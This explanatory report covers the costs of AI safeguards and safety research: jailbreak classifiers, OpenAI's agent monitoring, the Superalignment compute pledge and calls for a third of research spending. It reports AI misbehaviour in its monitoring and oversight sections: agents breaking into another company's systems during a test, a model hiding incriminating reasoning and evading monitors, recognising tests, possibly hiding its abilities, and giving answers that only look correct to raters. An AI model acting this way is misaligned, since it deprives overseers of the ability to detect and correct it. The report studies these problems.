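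Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the post announcing the method, reports that a prototype withstood thousands of hours of attempts to break it but refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of compute. The next version added 23.7 percent to the compute needed for inference and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, or about one extra refusal per 260 requests. It reduced the success rate of a large set of artificial jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design that surveys such safeguards, Anthropic deployed the classifiers with its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025.

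The accompanying paper, also called *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that the classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of the chemistry questions in a general knowledge test, but 26 percent of those in GPQA, a test written at the level of doctoral students. A working chemist could therefore face a refusal rate far above the average. The paper also reports that larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes while blocking as many attacks, so a developer can reduce wrongful refusals by using more compute.

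Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) cut both costs in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They first replaced the separate classifiers for requests and answers with one that reads each answer together with its request. This blocked attacks better but cost 50 percent more than the previous system. They then put a cheaper classifier in front of it, which passes on only the conversations that look suspicious. The cheaper classifier costs about a third as much per conversation and reads all the traffic, while the more expensive one reads about a tenth. If the more expensive one costs 1 unit per conversation, the average is 0.33 + 0.1 = 0.43 units, and the cheaper one accounts for 77 percent of that. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this made the system 5.4 times cheaper.

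The final version's first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers the main model produces internally while it writes, so it needs almost no extra compute. This cut the compute overhead by another factor of eight. Starting from 23.7 percent, the successive changes give overheads of about 36, 7 and 0.8 percent, which fits the roughly 1 percent reported in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Over 1,700 hours of trying to break the final version, testers found one serious weakness and no method that worked across all the test questions.

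Anthropic's estimate of a 1 percent added cost is for traffic on Claude Opus 4, while the new refusal rate of 0.05 percent comes from a month of traffic on the later Claude Sonnet 4.5. The classifiers would add a larger percentage to the cost of a model that was cheaper to run, because much of their own cost wouldn't fall with the model's. The 1 percent also excludes the cost of the research that made the system cheap, and is separate from the share of its compute that Anthropic says it spends on safety.

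The tests concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For the 1 percent, a developer gets better protection against people who want a model's help with such weapons. The figure doesn't measure what it would cost to stop a model from pursuing harmful goals of its own.

### Monitoring AI agents

AI agents are models that carry out tasks by using tools, such as running code or browsing the internet. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then expanded its monitoring. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) put the overhead at roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored, though it varied substantially between workloads.

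Like Anthropic's newest classifiers, the monitoring starts with detectors that use little compute and read the model's internal activity while it writes. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use much more compute to examine the agent's actions, its written reasoning and the whole course of the task. The investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

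The 20 percent applies only to monitored work. If that work took up half of a lab's compute, the overhead would be 10 percent of the lab's total. OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing that involved tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools. OpenAI wrote in its *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra's release in September, that it had extended the monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools, at "significant compute cost". It gave no percentage.

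The new safeguards also took time. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and on 18 August it was still holding back its largest planned training run. It used part of the delay to isolate its research systems from the internet and from each other. Whether that counts as a time-to-deployment tax on alignment depends on whether securing a lab against its own models is alignment work or ordinary computer security.

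An earlier system that monitored OpenAI's internal coding agents provides some evidence of the benefits of monitoring. IT Brief UK, a trade news site, reported that in five months the system had examined tens of millions of records of agents at work. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them caused by OpenAI's own deliberate tests, and none at the highest level. It flagged every incident that employees had separately reported, and found others that they might have missed. This is a good sign, but nobody knows how many incidents both the monitor and the staff missed.

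That gap matters more with Astra. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol did. OpenAI also found that Astra is better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. The lower number of flags could mean that Astra behaves better, as OpenAI's other tests suggest, or that some of its misbehaviour is harder to see. A lab could keep spending 20 percent on monitoring while catching a smaller share of misbehaviour.

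### Answers that people can't check

These measurements depend on people being able to recognise a good answer. The reading tests come with answer keys, InstructGPT's contractors judged answers to everyday requests, and Anthropic's testers knew what a dangerous answer about weapons would contain. Feedback on such tasks is fairly cheap, and failures show up as low scores.

Checking models' answers was already becoming difficult with the early models. Ouyang and colleagues generally told contractors to skip judgements that needed expertise they lacked. Contractors agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time, and most comparisons went to only one contractor to save money. Askell and colleagues asked people to compare models of different sizes. Ratings rose steadily with size up to 13 billion parameters, then barely changed between 13 and 52 billion. The researchers didn't believe the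 two largest models were equally good, and blamed the contractors, who had only simple instructions and an incentive to finish quickly. More skilled judges could have told the models apart but would have cost more, and there may be no judges skilled enough for a superhuman model.

Suppose a developer spends 2 percent of pretraining compute on RLHF for each of two models. One learns to give correct answers, and the other learns to give answers that look correct to raters. A mathematics test with an answer key will distinguish them. If the task is to write a research plan that no person can evaluate, both models get the same ratings, and the developer records a cost of 2 percent for each, even though only one is aligned. In Canale's terms, the developer has measured the spending without knowing whether either model reached the safety target.

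Behavioural tests have a similar weakness when a model can tell it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined Astra before its release. According to Transformer, a publication that covers AI, Apollo said that because Astra recognised tests more often, its low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about whether it was aligned. OpenAI itself wrote that it would probably fail to catch Astra if the model tried to hide its abilities.

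Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their work didn't directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems. They argued that studying current models is still useful because it shows what works and what doesn't, and because several proposals for aligning superhuman systems use RLHF as a component. They also had some evidence that alignment can spread beyond the tasks that people supervise. InstructGPT could often follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code, although these made up a tiny part of its training. If good behaviour spreads in the same way from tasks people can check to tasks they can't, the cost of aligning a much more capable model could stay low. The evidence for this is thin, because the researchers gave selected examples and no measured success rate. The training also didn't carry over completely, since InstructGPT sometimes answered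 in English when the instruction was in another language.

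## What did OpenAI's 20 percent pledge promise, and was it kept?

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a research team called Superalignment to address the problem that people won't be able to judge the work of a superhuman model. Leike led the team with Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its chief scientist. In its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. It aimed to solve the core technical problems in the same four years.

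OpenAI pledged compute because its plan depended on it. The company wanted to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI about as good at alignment research as a person, and then run it on a vast scale to align more capable systems. First, the team had to find a way to train the system on tasks that people struggle to evaluate, using other AI systems to help judge the answers. It would then automate the search for bad behaviour and suspicious internal workings in the trained system. Finally, it would test the whole procedure by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether its methods caught them.

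OpenAI didn't explain why it chose 20 percent. The announcement contains no calculation of how much compute the problem needs, so the pledge isn't an estimate of what alignment would require. The 20 percent figure is also unrelated to the roughly 20 percent overhead that OpenAI reported in 2026 for monitoring its agents.

### What the wording left open

OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had "secured to date" in July 2023, but not everyone read the pledge that way. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment* correctly gave the base as "today's secured computing power". The four years in the pledge were the period for spending the compute, but the South China Morning Post reported a fifth of the compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which a reader could take to include everything the company would acquire by 2027. Leike himself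 left out the qualification when he tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported.

"Secured" is vague too. OpenAI rents nearly all its chips from cloud companies, mostly on long contracts, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. A company with such contracts has secured the chips it already uses and, arguably, those its suppliers have agreed to deliver later. OpenAI didn't say which it meant or how large the total was, so nobody outside the company could work out what a fifth of it came to.

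The announcement also gave no schedule. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an investigation for Fortune, Kahn (2024) quoted a source familiar with the team's work who said OpenAI never set clear metrics for calculating the 20 percent. The team didn't know whether to expect "20% each year for four years" or "5% a year for four years". The pledge could even have meant 1 or 2 percent in each of the first three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

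The pledge also left unclear who would get the compute. OpenAI dedicated it to the problem of aligning superintelligence rather than to a specific team. Most readers assumed it was for the Superalignment team, because OpenAI announced the team and the pledge in the same post, which also asked researchers to apply for jobs on the team. The post called the team OpenAI's "chief basic research bet" but said the company expected "many teams to contribute", from developing new methods to putting them into use. Other groups at OpenAI working on aligning superintelligence could therefore have used some of the 20 percent.

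The pledge is much harder to read as covering all of OpenAI's safety work. The announcement describes the new team's work as "in addition to" existing work on making ChatGPT and other current models safer, and on risks such as misuse, disinformation and bias. If the 20 percent covered that work too, OpenAI could have kept its promise without giving superintelligence alignment any more compute than before.

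Finally, "compute" could mean all of a company's compute or only the part it uses for research. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training and $1.8 billion on serving customers. These figures are approximate because they come from documents OpenAI showed to investors, which included projections for the last quarter. A fifth of the total would have been nearly $1.4 billion that year, compared with $1 billion for a fifth of research and training compute. The larger sum equals 27 percent of research and training compute, close to the third of AI research spending that some researchers have called for.

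### How quickly a fixed amount shrinks

These numbers are an illustration and don't describe OpenAI. Suppose the compute a lab has secured by July 2023 can do 100 units of work a year, and the lab's capacity doubles every year. The table shows how much compute the lab would give to alignment under four versions of the pledge, in units and as a percentage of its capacity that year.

| Version of the pledge | Year 1 (capacity 100) | Year 2 (200) | Year 3 (400) | Year 4 (800) | Total (1,500) |
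|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units in all, spread evenly | 5 (5%) | 5 (2.5%) | 5 (1.25%) | 5 (0.6%) | 20 (1.3%) |
| 20 units in all, mostly at the end | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.5%) | 1 (0.25%) | 17 (2.1%) | 20 (1.3%) |
| A fifth of the original chips, kept running for four years | 20 (20%) | 20 (10%) | 20 (5%) | 20 (2.5%) | 80 (5.3%) |
| A fifth of each year's capacity | 20 (20%) | 40 (20%) | 80 (20%) | 160 (20%) | 300 (20%) |

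The most generous version gives alignment 15 times as much compute as the least generous, though "20 percent" could describe any of them. Part of the difference is whether the lab owes 20 units in total or 20 units a year, a fourfold gap over four years even without growth. The rest comes from growth, since keeping a fifth of the original chips running would be the same as giving a fifth of each year's capacity if the lab weren't growing.

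OpenAI has grown much faster than the lab in the table. It has disclosed the electrical power of the compute it uses, which was about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Newer chips do more work per watt, so computing power grew faster than electricity use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose from the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 386,000 and then to about 1.7 million, roughly a 17-fold increase in two years.

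There is no comparable figure for July 2023, but the end-of-2023 figure of 103,000 chips can stand in for it. A fifth of that is 20,600 chips. Keeping that many running would have taken 5.3 percent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2024 and 1.2 percent at the end of 2025. The version that spreads 20 units evenly would have taken a quarter as much, or 1.3 percent and then 0.3 percent.

These percentages are rough. The real pledge was smaller if OpenAI had fewer chips running in July 2023 than at the end of that year, or larger if it had already contracted for many more. Rounding adds further error, since 0.2 gigawatts could mean anything from 0.15 to 0.25. For the end of 2024, Epoch AI also made an estimate from OpenAI's spending on cloud computing, which gave about 506,000 chips and would lower the 5.3 percent to about 4.1. Despite these uncertainties, a fixed amount of 2023 compute became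 a tiny part of the company's total within about two years.

OpenAI's contracts have grown even faster than the chips it has running. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*, the company has reached 10 gigawatts of capacity in the United States, including 3 gigawatts that it contracted for in 90 days. Those 3 gigawatts are 15 times the capacity it was running at the end of 2023. A fifth of the 2023 amount would be 0.4 percent of the 10 gigawatts, though some of the 10 gigawatts is not yet running.

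### What the Superalignment team got

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, Leike resigned within days, and the company told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs. That week, Leike posted that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute, which made crucial research harder and harder to do.

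Kahn published his investigation on 21 May, after talking to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. They told him that OpenAI never set aside the promised compute. Instead, they said, the team got a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could request extra "flex" compute for new projects between reviews, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned the team down. According to the sources, Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Fortune.

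Sources gave different accounts of when the team's compute shortage developed. In November 2023, Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. Most of the staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever never came back to work. Five sources said that the shortage got worse after this, and that the team had lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another said that the team had problems with compute from the start. Both accounts could be true, since a shortage that began in the summer could have worsened in the winter. If the shortage started only in November, OpenAI might have intended to keep its promise until the power struggle, but an earlier start makes it harder to believe that the company ever had a plan for delivering the compute.

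All the sources were anonymous. They feared for their jobs or for the OpenAI shares they had already earned, because the company made departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it and told them they would lose their shares if they refused. Altman said he hadn't known about this provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it. People who take that risk are unlikely to pass on idle gossip. Members of a team that lost an internal fight over resources may still give a one-sided account, but Leike said much the same under his own name.

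The refusals show that the team wanted more compute than it received, but not that it could have used a fifth of OpenAI's. At 2024 prices, a fifth of the company's compute bill would have been about $54 million a year for each of the team's 25 members. OpenAI could have argued that such a small team had no use for that much and would get more compute as it grew. The team did publish some work, including a December 2023 paper on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but according to the sources, the shortage of compute kept it from pursuing more ambitious ideas it already had.

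Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike in reply and called for safety work that matched "the stakes of each new model". The approach they described relied mainly on rigorous testing of the models OpenAI was then developing. Kahn saw this as a shift away from theoretical work on making later, more powerful systems safe, which had been much of the Superalignment team's purpose.

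### The answer to the senators

In a US Senate (2024) letter dated 22 July, five senators, including Brian Schatz of Hawaii, asked Altman twelve questions about safety and employment practices. They first asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to AI safety research. If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage it was dedicating.

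The senators' wording helped OpenAI. They left out "secured to date" and asked about AI safety in general instead of the alignment of superintelligence, although their own footnote cited both the original announcement and the Fortune investigation. They also asked for the real percentage only if the answer was no. If OpenAI said yes, it would have to describe its steps but not give a number.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied to US lawmakers on 31 July that the company would continue to uphold its promise, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). He wrote that OpenAI had always intended the commitment to apply to safety efforts across the company, not to one team. The passage on compute gave no figure for what OpenAI had spent. The next day Altman posted a similar statement, introduced with the words "as we said last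 july", which NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* reproduced.

The 2024 statements differ from the 2023 one in almost every part.

| Statement | Share | Of what | For what | Over what period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement, July 2023 | 20% | Compute secured to date | Aligning superintelligence | The next four years |
| The senators' question, July 2024 | 20% | OpenAI's computing resources | Research on AI safety | Not stated |
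| Kwon's letter, July 2024 | At least 20% | Computing resources that OpenAI had secured | AI safety across the company | Multiple years |
| Altman's post, August 2024 | At least 20% | "The computing resources" | Safety efforts across the company | Not stated |

Kwon's version covers only the resources that OpenAI "had secured", so it excludes growth since July 2023. Someone who hadn't read the original announcement would probably miss this limit. Altman's post leaves it out and reads like a promise of a fifth of all OpenAI's resources. The words "at least" make the promise sound bigger than it was in 2023, but widening its purpose from aligning superintelligence to safety in general makes it much easier to keep.

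Kwon's claim that the commitment always covered safety work across the whole company contradicts the 2023 announcement, which describes work on current models as separate. Kwon had a point that OpenAI never reserved the compute for one team, because the announcement mentions many teams, but it mentions them as contributors to superintelligence alignment. The defence also came late, as OpenAI had the chance to give it to Fortune in May and didn't reply.

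### The New Yorker's figure and the 2026 trial

Fortune's sources said the team never got close to 20 percent, but they didn't say how much it got. In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a New Yorker article on Altman and OpenAI. According to Tech Brew, a technology news site, they reported that the Superalignment team received only around 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware. If that percentage is a share of the company's chips, the team's share of computing power was even smaller, because older chips are slower.

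The two reports agree, but they may not be independent, since the team had only about 25 members and some of the same people may have talked to both publications. Tech Brew's summary also doesn't specify what the 1 to 2 percent is a share of. It is presumably OpenAI's compute at the time, since the summary compares the figure with the promised fifth of the company's computing power. On Epoch AI's estimate of the 2024 compute bill, that would be roughly $70 million to $140 million over a full year, which is a lot of money for 25 researchers but only a twentieth to a tenth of what a fifth would have cost.

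Farrow and Marantz also asked to speak to OpenAI's researchers on existential safety, the work of preventing AI from wiping out or permanently disempowering humanity. A company representative seemed confused and replied, "That's not, like, a thing." Altman told them that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". He had promised at least a fifth of the company's computing resources for safety, and whether he kept that promise depends heavily on whether "safety-adjacent" work counts.

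The article came up in court soon afterwards, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Tech Brew's *Altman’s day in court* reported that Musk's lawyer tried to question Altman about it, but the judge quickly stopped the lawyer.

Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified that she learned at the end of 2024 of the company's plans to dissolve its AGI Readiness team and disband Superalignment, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site in California. She could have looked for another job at OpenAI but saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, so she left. She thought the company would struggle to achieve its mission without that work. Under cross-examination, she acknowledged that developing commercial products required computing power.

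Campbell's date for the end of Superalignment is about seven months later than Fortune's. Fortune's is more likely to be right, because Kahn wrote within days of the events and Campbell was remembering them more than a year later. If the team had kept working until the end of 2024, it would have had longer to receive its compute, but still no more than about a year and a half of the promised four years.

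### Which readings make 1 to 2 percent a breach?

OpenAI's best defence is that it worded the promise loosely and critics are holding it to something it never said. Whether this defence works depends on how the promise is read. In the table, the 1 to 2 percent is treated as a share of all OpenAI's compute between July 2023 and May 2024.

| Reading of the pledge | What it required by May 2024 | Is 1 to 2 percent a breach? |
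|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all OpenAI's compute, for the team | 20% of compute | Yes, by a factor of 10 to 20 |
| A fifth of the chips secured in July 2023, kept running, for the team | About 12% of compute | Yes, by a factor of 6 to 12 |
| A fixed amount of work, spread evenly, for the team | About 5 units a year, against 2 to 4 received | Behind schedule |
| A fixed amount of work at any time in the four years | Nothing yet | No, at least until July 2027 |
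| Work on aligning superintelligence by any team | Depends on the schedule | Only if other teams used little |
| All safety work in the company | Depends on the schedule | Nobody outside OpenAI can tell |

The 12 percent figure is based on the assumption that OpenAI's compute grew at a steady rate between Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2023 and the end of 2024. If so, a fifth of the 2023 chips would still have made up about 12 percent of the total in May. The "2 to 4 units" come from a similar calculation. If the company's capacity was 100 units a year in July 2023 and was quadrupling annually, it averaged about 195 over the team's ten and a half months. With 1 to 2 percent of that capacity, the team received compute at a rate of about 2 to 4 units a year, while an even schedule required 5.

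Fortune's sources said that the team never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. That would have been true even if OpenAI was keeping its pledge on the even schedule, because it would have delivered only about 4 of the 20 units by May 2024. The case for a shortfall on this reading therefore depends on the New Yorker's figure. At the upper end of that figure, the shortfall is small enough to disappear if the growth estimate is somewhat too low.

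There is some case for reading the pledge as letting OpenAI deliver the compute at any time. The team planned to build an automated researcher before using vast amounts of compute, so a sensible schedule might have kept most of it for the later years. But a team that expected its compute later is unlikely to have kept asking for more in its first year, and the sources described no schedule that would explain the refusals. OpenAI then disbanded the team, which it had called its chief bet for solving the problem. It could still have given the compute to other teams, but it has published no account of doing so, and its representative's answer to the New Yorker doesn't suggest that it did.

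The announcement is best read as promising a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 to superintelligence alignment, mostly but not only through the Superalignment team. It doesn't favour any particular schedule. People usually judge an ambiguous promise partly by what the person making it must have known others would understand. OpenAI used this one to recruit researchers, and the team's co-leader publicly celebrated the share of compute. Anyone who joined on that basis could reasonably have expected more than 1 or 2 percent, with refusals whenever the team asked for extra. By that standard, OpenAI broke its promise to the team, though it hasn't yet broken the promise as literally worded, because the four years don't end until July 2027.

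OpenAI could also keep the literal version of the pledge with a small share of its compute. Doing a fifth of the work its end-2023 chips could do in a year would take about 1.2 percent of its end-2025 compute for one year. The more demanding version, a fifth of those chips for all four years, would take 4.7 percent for one year. If the company counts all safety work, especially the RLHF that also makes its products sell, it has probably done this already. OpenAI could then truthfully say it had kept the 20 percent pledge, even though the team it announced with the pledge never got the compute.

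## Where does the call for a third of AI research spending come from, and has anyone met it?

Three months after OpenAI's pledge, 24 mostly academic researchers asked companies for more in a short paper, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023). Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton did much of the early work on the neural networks behind today's AI, and their co-authors included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They asked major technology companies and public funders to put "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" into "ensuring safety and ethical use". They kept the request in the revised version that *Science* published in May 2024 as *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*.

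The call is for a third of spending on AI research and development, which includes salaries and compute but not the cost of serving customers. Reuters' *Governments, firms should spend more on AI safety, top researchers say* (2023) reported this correctly. Hemmadi (2023), in *Bengio, Hinton and others call for more enforcement, spending on AI safety*, wrote that the academics wanted at least a third of companies' budgets. That would be a far larger demand on a company like Google, which spends on many things besides AI research.

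### What the third would pay for

Bengio and colleagues listed six research problems in 2023, and thought that making AI systems more capable was unlikely to solve some of them:

- Oversight and honesty: more capable systems are better at exploiting weaknesses in testing, for example by giving false but convincing answers.
- Robustness: systems behave unpredictably in new situations, or when someone sets out to trick them.
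- Interpretability: researchers can test large models only by trial and error, and need to understand their inner workings.
- Inclusive development: developers need ways to reduce bias and to take account of the values of the many groups AI will affect.
- Risk evaluation: some dangerous abilities come to light only during training or well after release, and developers need to detect them earlier.
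- Emerging challenges: future systems may fail in ways that researchers have so far seen only in theory, such as pretending to obey or getting round a shutdown mechanism.

The *Science* version lists nine problems. The new ones are testing whether a system is aligned, assessing risk, and helping society withstand harm when safety measures fail.

The proposed third covers more than research on aligning superhuman AI. It was meant to include work with powerful future systems in view, but a company could spend the whole third on reducing bias and making its chatbot more reliable and still meet the demand as worded. OpenAI's 20 percent was for aligning superintelligence alone, so a company that met the larger demand could still do less alignment research than OpenAI had promised.

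### From budgets to compute

The demand reappeared a week later in a statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists from China and the West. IDAIS (2023) asked the leading developers to commit at least a third of their AI research and development spending to safety, and asked government agencies to fund academic and non-profit research on safety and governance "in at least the same proportion". That phrase could mean a third of what an agency spends on AI, or an amount that keeps pace with the companies' spending.

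The statement isn't independent support for the figure. Bengio, Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the meeting, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), and all four had signed the earlier paper. Unlike the paper, the statement covers only leading developers and leaves out "ethical use", so fewer companies would have to pay and less of their work would count.

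Hinton has since stated the demand as a share of computing power. In June 2024 he wanted companies to use 20 to 30 percent of their computing resources to study how AI might escape human control, according to BNN Bloomberg's *'50-50 chance' that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024). In April 2025 he raised this to "like a third", CBS News reported in *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*.

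| Who and when | Share | Of what | For what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, October 2023 | At least a third | AI research budgets of major technology companies and public funders | Safety and ethical use |
| IDAIS, October 2023 | At least a third | Leading developers' AI research spending | Safety |
| Hinton, June 2024 | 20 to 30% | Companies' compute | Studying how AI might evade control |
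| Hinton, April 2025 | About a third | Companies' compute | Safety research |

A third of all compute is much more than a third of research compute, because labs also use compute to serve customers. The economist Li Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a lab that starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. In Gan's baseline, the speed of capability research rises with the square root of its compute, so halving the compute cuts the speed by about 29 percent. The table applies these assumptions to both versions of the demand, and assumes that the whole research budget goes to compute.

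| Version of the demand | Safety | Capability research | Customers | Speed of capability research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's starting point | 5% | 50% | 45% | 100% |
| A third of research compute, taken from capability research | 18.3% | 36.7% | 45% | 86% |
| A third of research compute, taken from customers | 25% | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| A third of all compute, taken from capability research | 33.3% | 21.7% | 45% | 66% |
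| A third of all compute, taken from customers | 33.3% | 50% | 16.7% | 100% |

If customers keep their share of compute, meeting the 2023 demand would slow this lab's capability research by 14 percent, and meeting Hinton's 2025 version would slow it by 34 percent. The low end of his 2024 range, 20 percent of all compute, is almost the same amount as a third of the lab's research compute. To avoid any slowdown, the lab would have to cut its customers' compute by 44 percent to meet the 2023 demand, or by 63 percent to meet Hinton's 2025 version.

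### Why a third?

Bengio and colleagues gave one reason for choosing a third, that it would be "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". If all AI research counts as either safety or capabilities, though, a third for safety leaves twice as much for capabilities, and equal funding would take half. The reason works better if much of the budget goes to neither, for example to turning finished models into products, so that safety and capabilities could each get a third. The *Science* version cites *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 paper by Dan Hendrycks and others, in support of the sentence. That paper sets out research problems, which helps to explain what the money is for but not why it should be a third.

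The figure seems to have come from a more general wish for balance. In June 2023 Hinton told a technology conference in Toronto that 99 very smart people were trying to make AI better and one was trying to stop it taking over, and that "maybe you want to be more balanced", according to TRT World's *'AI Godfather' calls on govts for regulation before machines take control*. Hemmadi wrote that Bengio and Hinton had both argued, before the paper, for a ratio as high as one to one. Their paper asks for one to two, or a third. They and their 22 co-authors describe it as a consensus paper, and the group may well have settled on less than Bengio and Hinton wanted, though that is a guess.

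Hinton's reason for the 2024 figure was uncertainty. Nobody has ever dealt with anything more intelligent than people, so he thought it wise to do "lots of empirical experiments" while AI is slightly less intelligent than we are and we still have a chance of staying in control. This is a good argument for spending much more than companies do now, but it doesn't favour a third over a quarter or a half, because nobody knows how many experiments would be enough.

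He told a Canadian Senate committee in February 2026 that we know how to prevent climate change, by not burning carbon and planting a lot of trees, but we don't know how to live with AI more intelligent than ourselves, or whether we can (Senate of Canada, *Evidence*, 2026). Economists can estimate the cost of replacing the world's coal plants, but not the cost of a solution that nobody has found, so the proposed third is a judgement about how much effort to put into looking for one.

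Gan's model suggests that justifying a particular share requires estimates of how dangerous each stage of AI development is, how much safety research reduces the danger, and how much customers lose when a lab moves compute to safety. In one run, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent if the lab develops AI at full speed. Extra safety compute lowers it to 51 percent, but customers lose about two months' service over a period that would otherwise last 18 months. If the chance at full speed is 25 percent, the same policy lowers it to 14 percent. Gan describes these as results of a scenario built from judgements about risk, so they can't settle how much to spend. Any case for a third would have to assume values for the quantities in the model, which nobody has measured.

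### Objections to a fixed share

Extra money won't produce much research if too few people can do it. Hinton told the senators that maybe 1 percent of AI researchers, or fewer, work on the threat from AI more intelligent than people. Raising that share to a third would take at least 33 times as many researchers, and most would have to come from other kinds of AI research. Even with enough people, companies could spend the money badly, as Christiano warned.

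The demand may be stated in compute partly because compute is easier to redirect than staff. OpenAI's Superalignment team also reportedly had ideas that it lacked the compute to try. Money moved from capability research to safety would do some good even if it were poorly used. In Gan's model, slowing capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new capability arrives, though it also prolongs the danger at each capability level.

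Labs could also reach a third by relabelling work they already do. If a lab spends 4 percent of its research budget on alignment research, 12 percent on RLHF, 10 percent on making its models more reliable and 8 percent on testing them before release, it could report a safety share of 34 percent without starting any new projects. It could fit all of this work under the headings in Bengio and colleagues' list.

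A regulator would struggle to object, because safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research, and genuine safety research can also make models more capable. Gan notes that chips are easy to detect and count, and that cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. A rule on how much compute goes to customers would therefore be easier to enforce than a rule on how a lab divides its research. IDAIS also wanted independent audits of frontier developers, but these would cover information security and model safety, and might not examine research accounts.

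A fixed share also ignores how dangerous the research is. Under the 2023 paper's wording, a large company that makes only translation software would be expected to spend the same third as one training the most capable general models. IDAIS avoids much of this problem by limiting its call to leading developers. But a single lab's needs can still change over time. Cotton-Barratt, for example, predicted that the safety tax would rise to a peak and then fall. In Gan's baseline, moving compute from customers to safety does more good early on, because knowledge gained early reduces all the later risks.

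The demand allows for some of this because a third is a minimum. Gan also offers some support for fixing a share before anyone knows how well safety research works. Among the constant shares Gan tested, a regulator who had to choose without knowing this did almost as well as one who knew, as long as safety research didn't also speed up capabilities, though much of it probably does.

Besides spending, Bengio and colleagues wanted companies to be required to show that their plans keep risks below an acceptable level, under standards that depend on what a model can do. When IDAIS published its statement, Russell said that developers who can't demonstrate safety "cannot build or deploy their systems", according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. Hinton made a similar proposal in 2026, Financial Express reported in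 *‘Same as pharma’*. He wanted AI companies to convince a regulator before releasing a product, as drug companies do, and estimated that getting a drug approved costs about a billion dollars.

Under such a system, the cost depends on the evidence the regulator requires. Safety work might take very little of a developer's budget for a harmless product and far more than a third for a dangerous one. But approval can't work until the regulator can tell whether a system is safe, and Bengio and colleagues wrote that if advanced autonomous AI existed today, nobody would know how to make it safe or properly test its safety. This is a strong argument for spending a lot on testing research now, even if nobody can say how much is enough.

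### What governments and companies have done

The paper appeared a week before the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England, which gave governments an early chance to take up the demand. The UK government (2023) announced afterwards that the governments there had reached a "shared ambition to invest" in public testing and other safety research, but it did not specify a share of spending. Hinton told the Canadian senators that Britain then spent about £100 million to set up one of the best safety research groups in the world. That would meet IDAIS's demand for a third only if Britain's total spending on AI research were about £300 million or less.

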